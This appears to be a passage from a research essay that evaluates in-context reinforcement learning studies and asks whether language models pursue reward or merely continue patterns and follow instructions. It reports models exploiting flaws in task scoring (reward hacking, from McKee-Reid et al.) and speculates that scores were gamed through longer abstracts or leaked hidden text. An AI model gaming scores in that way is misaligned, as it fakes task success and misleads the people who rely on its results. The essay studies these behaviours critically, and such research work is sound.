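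Song and colleagues mention no limit on length and don't report how long the abstracts became. A model could therefore have raised its score from 0.44 to 0.59 partly by writing more each round. It would then have learned from the reward that long abstracts score well, which is a weakness of the measure, but nothing about the papers. Capping the length of the abstracts, or plotting length against the number of rounds, would show how much of the gain came from longer abstracts.

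The scores quite possibly did reveal some of the hidden text. Suppose an abstract has 200 words. If two drafts differ by one word and the second scores 1/200 higher, the new word is in the abstract. The rise from 0.44 to 0.59 corresponds to 30 more of the abstract's words, or about one every seven rounds. Each score can take 201 values, so it carries at most 7.7 bits, and 200 scores carry at most about 1,500 bits. The real figure is lower because the scores cluster together, but 30 extra words require far less than the maximum.

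The comparison with 1,024 independent attempts is less demanding than it sounds. Picking one text out of 1,024 uses at most 10 bits of information about the hidden abstract, however precise the scores are. ICRL prompting can use every score along the way, but so can a simple search program that never shows the model a score. The program keeps the best draft, asks the model to change a few words, and accepts the change only if the score rises. Song and colleagues didn't include this comparison, but if the program also reached 0.59 in 200 rounds, the result would be evidence that guided search works, not that the model learns from rewards in its prompt.

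The new abstracts are also weaker evidence of learning than they seem, because the model had already seen nearly all of their words. A paper's title suggests much of its abstract's vocabulary, and words like "we", "the" and "results" are common to abstracts. The meaningless labels are a cleaner test because the model couldn't have predicted from prior knowledge which number went with each query.

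### The duck test

Song and colleagues' duck test takes its name from the saying that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one. It covers five behaviours of the prompted model:

1. It maximises the reward.
2. It trades off exploration and exploitation.
3. It improves as its context grows.
4. It does worse when it sees only recent attempts.
5. It does worse without rewards.

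Much simpler processes pass the same test. One example would be a program with no language model that stores each bank query it has labelled correctly. It gives a new query the label of the most similar stored one, or a random label if none is similar. Its accuracy rises as the store grows. It explores by guessing when it has nothing to copy, and otherwise exploits by copying a stored label. It does worse with a small store, and without rewards it cannot identify which queries to store. The program therefore passes on all five counts, even though its improvement comes only from copying past successes.

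Monea and colleagues explain their results similarly. They write that once exploration has produced some successes and the filter has removed the failures, "conventional ICL abilities (i.e., learning from demonstrations)" account for the strong improvement. On this view, the reinforcement learning happens in the loop as a whole, where the model guesses and imitates while the program selects which guesses to keep.

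Song and colleagues try to separate their method from imitation by keeping failures in the prompt. They argue that the model learns from these failures, which it could not do by only imitating successes. This is the right distinction, but their five behaviours don't test it. The second behaviour is also weak evidence because their prompts explicitly tell the model to explore or to exploit. When they told it to exploit in every round, with the rewards still in the prompt, it did about as well as with the full method, so alternating between the two may contribute little.

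Under Moeini and colleagues' broad definition, a model that imitates its own successes is still doing reinforcement learning, but the label then implies much less about the model. It is more useful to ask whether the model does anything beyond copying.

Suppose a model has to choose a number, and its prompt shows that 100 scored 3, 200 scored 5 and 300 scored 7. A model that imitates the best attempt answers 300 or something close to it, whereas a model that uses the scores to improve its policy tries 400. It can do this without having seen a good answer, because the poor attempts show that higher numbers score better. An experimenter could run the same test on essays or programs by removing the best attempts from the prompt and checking whether the remaining ones still lead to better answers with their true scores than with false scores.

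The table compares what each explanation predicts with what the experiments have found.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Task recognition | Accuracy levels off early, and meaningless labels prevent any gain | Wrong for meaningless labels, but probably a large part of the gains with real names |
| Task learning | Models can learn meaningless labels, and accuracy grows with the number of correct examples | Confirmed, though slow when the model has to find the examples itself |
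| Search | The loop does no better than enough independent attempts | Unclear: the loop won in the Game of 24 and on the abstracts, but without equal computation or a length limit |
| Reward-driven improvement | Scored failures help, and false scores do serious harm | Mostly not found: failures lowered accuracy in Naive ICRL, and false scores changed little for Kwon and colleagues |

Kwon and colleagues argue from this pattern that what the model already knows limits direct ICRL, and that its reported successes are mostly on tasks where a capable model could already produce high-scoring answers. The meaningless labels are a partial exception, since Llama had no reason to prefer any number for any query, but they don't test whether ICRL can overcome a wrong preference.

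A run with the real label names shuffled, so that "card arrival" is the correct label for a stolen card, would test whether prior knowledge can override the evidence in the prompt. If it can, accuracy should stay low even with many correct examples. If prior knowledge only speeds up the search for answers, shuffled names should be a little harder to learn than numbers. In the bandit experiments with misleading option names, some models kept choosing the option with the best name after it had given the lowest rewards, which suggests that they would do very badly on shuffled labels, at least at the start.

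## Does the improvement show that a pretrained model pursues reward?

The improvement doesn't show that a pretrained model pursues reward, because most of the results also fit two other, more ordinary explanations. The model may be predicting how a list of attempts continues, or it may be following the prompt's instructions. The main studies used models tuned to follow instructions, and most of their prompts asked for better answers. Some early experiments with base models (trained only to predict text) did produce learning, but in the clearest case a separate program chose the actions.

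### Three explanations

- **Reward pursuit:** the model gives an answer because it is likely to score well.
- **Continuation:** the model predicts the next item in a document, and a list of improving attempts most naturally continues with a better one.
- **Instruction-following:** the prompt tells the model to do better, and the model uses the scores as information about how to comply.

The explanations make different predictions when an experimenter changes the set-up.

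| Explanation | No instruction to improve | Reward conflicts with the task | Base model instead of a tuned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward pursuit | Scores still rise | The model goes for the reward, and the task suffers | Scores rise only if pretraining is enough to produce the pursuit |
| Continuation | Scores still rise | The model continues whatever trend the attempts show | Scores still rise |
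| Instruction-following | The rise shrinks or disappears | The model does what the prompt asks | The rise mostly disappears |

Reward pursuit and continuation are hard to tell apart in this table. Ordering the attempts from best to worst would separate them better. If the scores in the prompt fall from 9 to 2, a model that continues the pattern would produce another poor attempt, whereas a model that pursues reward would go back to whatever earned the 9.

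### What the prompts asked for

Monea and colleagues told their models, "You must answer correctly, using previous feedback to make better predictions." The prompt defines a correct answer as one that gets positive feedback, so a model that obeys the prompt should behave the same way as one that pursues the reward.

The instruction to improve was not enough by itself, since Naive ICRL used it and barely improved. It also seems unnecessary when the model has enough correct examples. The supervised runs had the highest accuracy, and their example prompt only tells the model to answer the questions.

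Song and colleagues made the request more explicit, with an exploitation instruction to "try your best to produce a response that can achieve higher rewards." If the rewards then go up, the model may simply be following that instruction.

### Taking the instruction away

Song and colleagues also tested a version with no instruction to explore or exploit. They plot its results on the Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld, showing both the best score so far and the score of each attempt. They name three other versions as the best performers: ICRL Preset, ICRL Autonomous and one that asked for higher rewards in every round. They don't give a number for how far behind the version without the instruction was.

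The paper concludes that the method is quite robust to different prompts. But the three best versions all include a request for higher rewards at least some of the time, so the results show that the method is robust to how often the request appears, not that it would work as well without the request.

A lower curve without the instruction wouldn't prove that the model was only obeying it, either. Removing the instruction also removes the request for a completely different answer, so the attempts may become less varied, which would lower the running maximum. The remaining prompt also isn't neutral, because it labels the numbers "Reward", and the ScienceWorld description includes an instruction to complete an experiment and a warning that certain mistakes will make the agent fail.

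The programming tests by Kwon and colleagues are cleaner because the prompt doesn't ask for a better program than before. It says only that the model is solving the same task again, that earlier attempts and their test results follow, and that it should return only code. Scores still rose above those of independent attempts, so the rise doesn't depend on an explicit request to improve. But the rise was about as large when the prompt showed the attempts without scores, which fits continuation better than reward pursuit.

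Independent attempts helped Qwen-3.5-9B as much as the history from a full run. The simplest version of continuation, in which the model extends an upward trend, doesn't explain this because independent attempts have no such trend. The model may just produce more programs of the kind it has been shown.

To discourage continuation, Kwon and colleagues also instructed the model not to imitate repeated failures and to try a meaningfully different direction. The table shows how many of the new programs matched one of the ten earlier attempts.

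| Prompt | Programs matching an earlier attempt |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 16.3% |
| Attempts with true scores | 30.5% |
| The same, with the instruction to try something different | about 30% |
| The same attempts, all scored zero | about 27% |
| A written summary instead of the attempts | about 12% |

The instruction had almost no effect, but replacing the raw attempts with a summary removed all the extra copying. Some short programs have only one natural solution, which limits how far any instruction could lower these figures. Still, the figures could clearly fall below 30%, because the model matched far fewer attempts when it hadn't seen them.

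GPT-4.1 responded much more to instructions in Song and colleagues' experiment, where its success rate on the Game of 24 rose and fell as the instruction alternated. Instruction-following therefore explains their results more plausibly than it explains Kwon and colleagues'. The two studies may have measured different things, though they use the same name for them.

### Models trained only to predict text

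None of the three main studies compares a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Song and colleagues label one row of their results "Base", but this appears to mean the model without the methods for repeated attempts. Comparing base and instruction-tuned models would be easy to add to Monea and colleagues' experiment, because constrained decoding would force even a base model to answer with a valid label.

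The best evidence on base models is older. Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, tested five models trained on ordinary text or program code. Policy iteration is a classic reinforcement learning method that alternates between estimating how good each action is under the current policy and switching to the actions that look best. Their version works like this:

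1. For each action available to the agent, the model predicts the reward, whether the episode ends and what state comes next. Its prompt contains examples of the same action from the agent's history.
2. The model predicts what the agent would do next by continuing some of its recent episodes. It repeats both kinds of prediction until the imagined episode ends.
3. A program adds up the imagined rewards, giving later ones less weight. The total is the estimated value of the first action.
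4. The program takes the action with the highest value and adds the real result to the history.

One task was a chain of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. The agent can move left, move right or "try goal", which ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 at position 4 and 0 anywhere else. Suppose the agent is at position 2 and the discount factor is 0.8. Trying the goal immediately is worth 0. If the model simulates going right twice and then trying the goal, the reward comes on the third step, and going right is worth 0.8² = 0.64. If it simulates going left and then turning back, the reward comes on the fifth step, and going left is worth 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, so the program goes right.

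The method can keep improving because each good choice is added to the history. The model then imitates better episodes when it simulates future steps, so the value estimates in step 3 become more accurate for a competent agent, and the program chooses better actions.

Only the largest model, the code-davinci-001 version of OpenAI's Codex, learned consistently on all six tasks. The tasks were small (the maze was a three-by-three grid), and the prompts for the harder ones needed hints. On the chain, for example, the hint was whether the agent was at the goal.

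These prompts consisted of lines of Python such as `assert done` and contained no instructions to follow, so a base model can be part of a system that learns from reward. But the pursuit of reward happens in step 4, which is ordinary code. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes the design as three language models, one each for the policy, the transitions between states and the rewards. These models only have to predict accurately. They don't have to prefer a high reward to a low one, and if step 4 chose the lowest value instead of the highest, the same predictions would steer the agent away from the goal.

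Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, relied on continuation more directly. They treated improvement as a sequence to extend, with attempts ordered from the lowest reward to the highest. A simplified, invented prompt for balancing a pole on a moving cart might look like this:

```
total reward 12:  left left left right
total reward 31:  left right left left
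total reward 58:  left right right left
total reward 90:
```

The model completes the last line with moves that seem to fit a reward of 90. It can do this without preferring high scores, since the experimenter wrote the 90. If the experimenter wrote 5 instead, a good predictor would supply a bad attempt, while a model that pursued reward would have a reason not to.

Mirchandani and colleagues gave a model reward-labelled attempts and live feedback, and it found its way through a small grid and discovered a simple controller for the pole. It also improved simple movements when a person rewarded it with a "clicker", as in dog training. They considered these abilities insufficient to replace specialised algorithms.

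Their other tests show that models can continue patterns that have no meaning in words. On 800 puzzles about coloured grids, written as digits, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85. When random tokens replaced the digits, it still solved 44 on average. On artificial sequence puzzles, it scored 75% and Google's PaLM scored 74%. Because text-davinci-003 was instruction-tuned and the original PaLM was a base model, these similar scores suggest that tuning may not matter much for this skill. But PaLM solved only 42 of the grid puzzles, and the two models differ in many other ways.

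Monea and colleagues summarise both early studies as finding that models "cannot learn in general". This is fair if it means that learning was unreliable across models and tasks, since four of the five models that Brooks and colleagues tested didn't learn consistently. But it is misleading about the best results. The largest Codex model learned on every task, with help from a program, and Mirchandani and colleagues report several successes, though all on simple problems.

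### When the reward and the task disagree

The test is stronger when reward conflicts with the task, because a model can't satisfy both. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid and colleagues had models attempt tasks repeatedly and reflect in writing on the feedback. Models trained to be honest sometimes exploited flaws in how a task was scored instead of doing it as intended. A model that pursues reward would do this, but so would a model that understood its task as getting a high score. The written reflection also makes the method closer to Reflexion than to direct ICRL.

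Kwon and colleagues' study created a milder conflict by flipping the scores, so that the prompt scored bad programs highly. A model that pursued high scores should have written more programs like those and lost its advantage over independent attempts. The tested model kept its advantage. Llama also improved with inverted verdicts when its prompt included a random tenth of its history.

These results are evidence that the model doesn't simply pursue whatever the prompt calls a reward. But it could still be trying to pass the tests and detecting from the code that the scores are wrong. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model fails to understand the reward or understands it but follows its own preferences, and that they haven't fully tested rewards that conflict with those preferences.

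### Is "goal pursuit" the right description?

Saying that a pretrained model pursues reward can help predict its behaviour. The description is useful, whatever happens inside the model, if changing the reward reliably changes what the model does in new tasks and in the expected direction. Kwon and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they flipped only the best attempt's score, the share of new programs that copied that attempt fell from 3.0% to 1.6% (their appendix gives 2.4%). When they flipped only the worst attempt's score, the model copied that attempt slightly more. Both changes are small, but in the direction expected of a model that pursues reward.

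Song and colleagues appeal to the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of some reward. The hypothesis supports their description less than it might seem to, because even if every goal amounts to maximising a reward, something can raise a reward without having that reward as its goal. The program described earlier, which only copies stored answers, is an example.

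The main reason not to say that a pretrained model pursues reward is that a simpler description may be enough. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that "pattern completion" more accurately describes what a model does with examples in a prompt. Human writing is full of series whose items share a pattern, so training on it teaches a model to continue such series, and a list of attempts with scores is one of them.

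Pattern completion can't settle the question by itself, though, because a model that did pursue reward would also produce text this way. A model may have to work out what would score well to predict the next attempt of an agent that is getting better. Laskin and colleagues' network, trained only to predict actions, improved by trial and error on new tasks. It may therefore be hard to tell from ordinary runs whether a model is only predicting such an agent or has become one.

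A tendency to pursue reward should be easier to detect when the prompt asks for a low score. In such a test, the model would receive the same attempts and scores, but the prompt would tell it to earn as little reward as possible. If the model lowers its score as readily as it raised it before, it was using the scores as information and its goal came from the prompt. If it keeps drifting towards high scores, the case for reward pursuit becomes much stronger. This matters for deployment because a developer can correct a badly chosen goal by rewriting the prompt only if the goal comes from the prompt.
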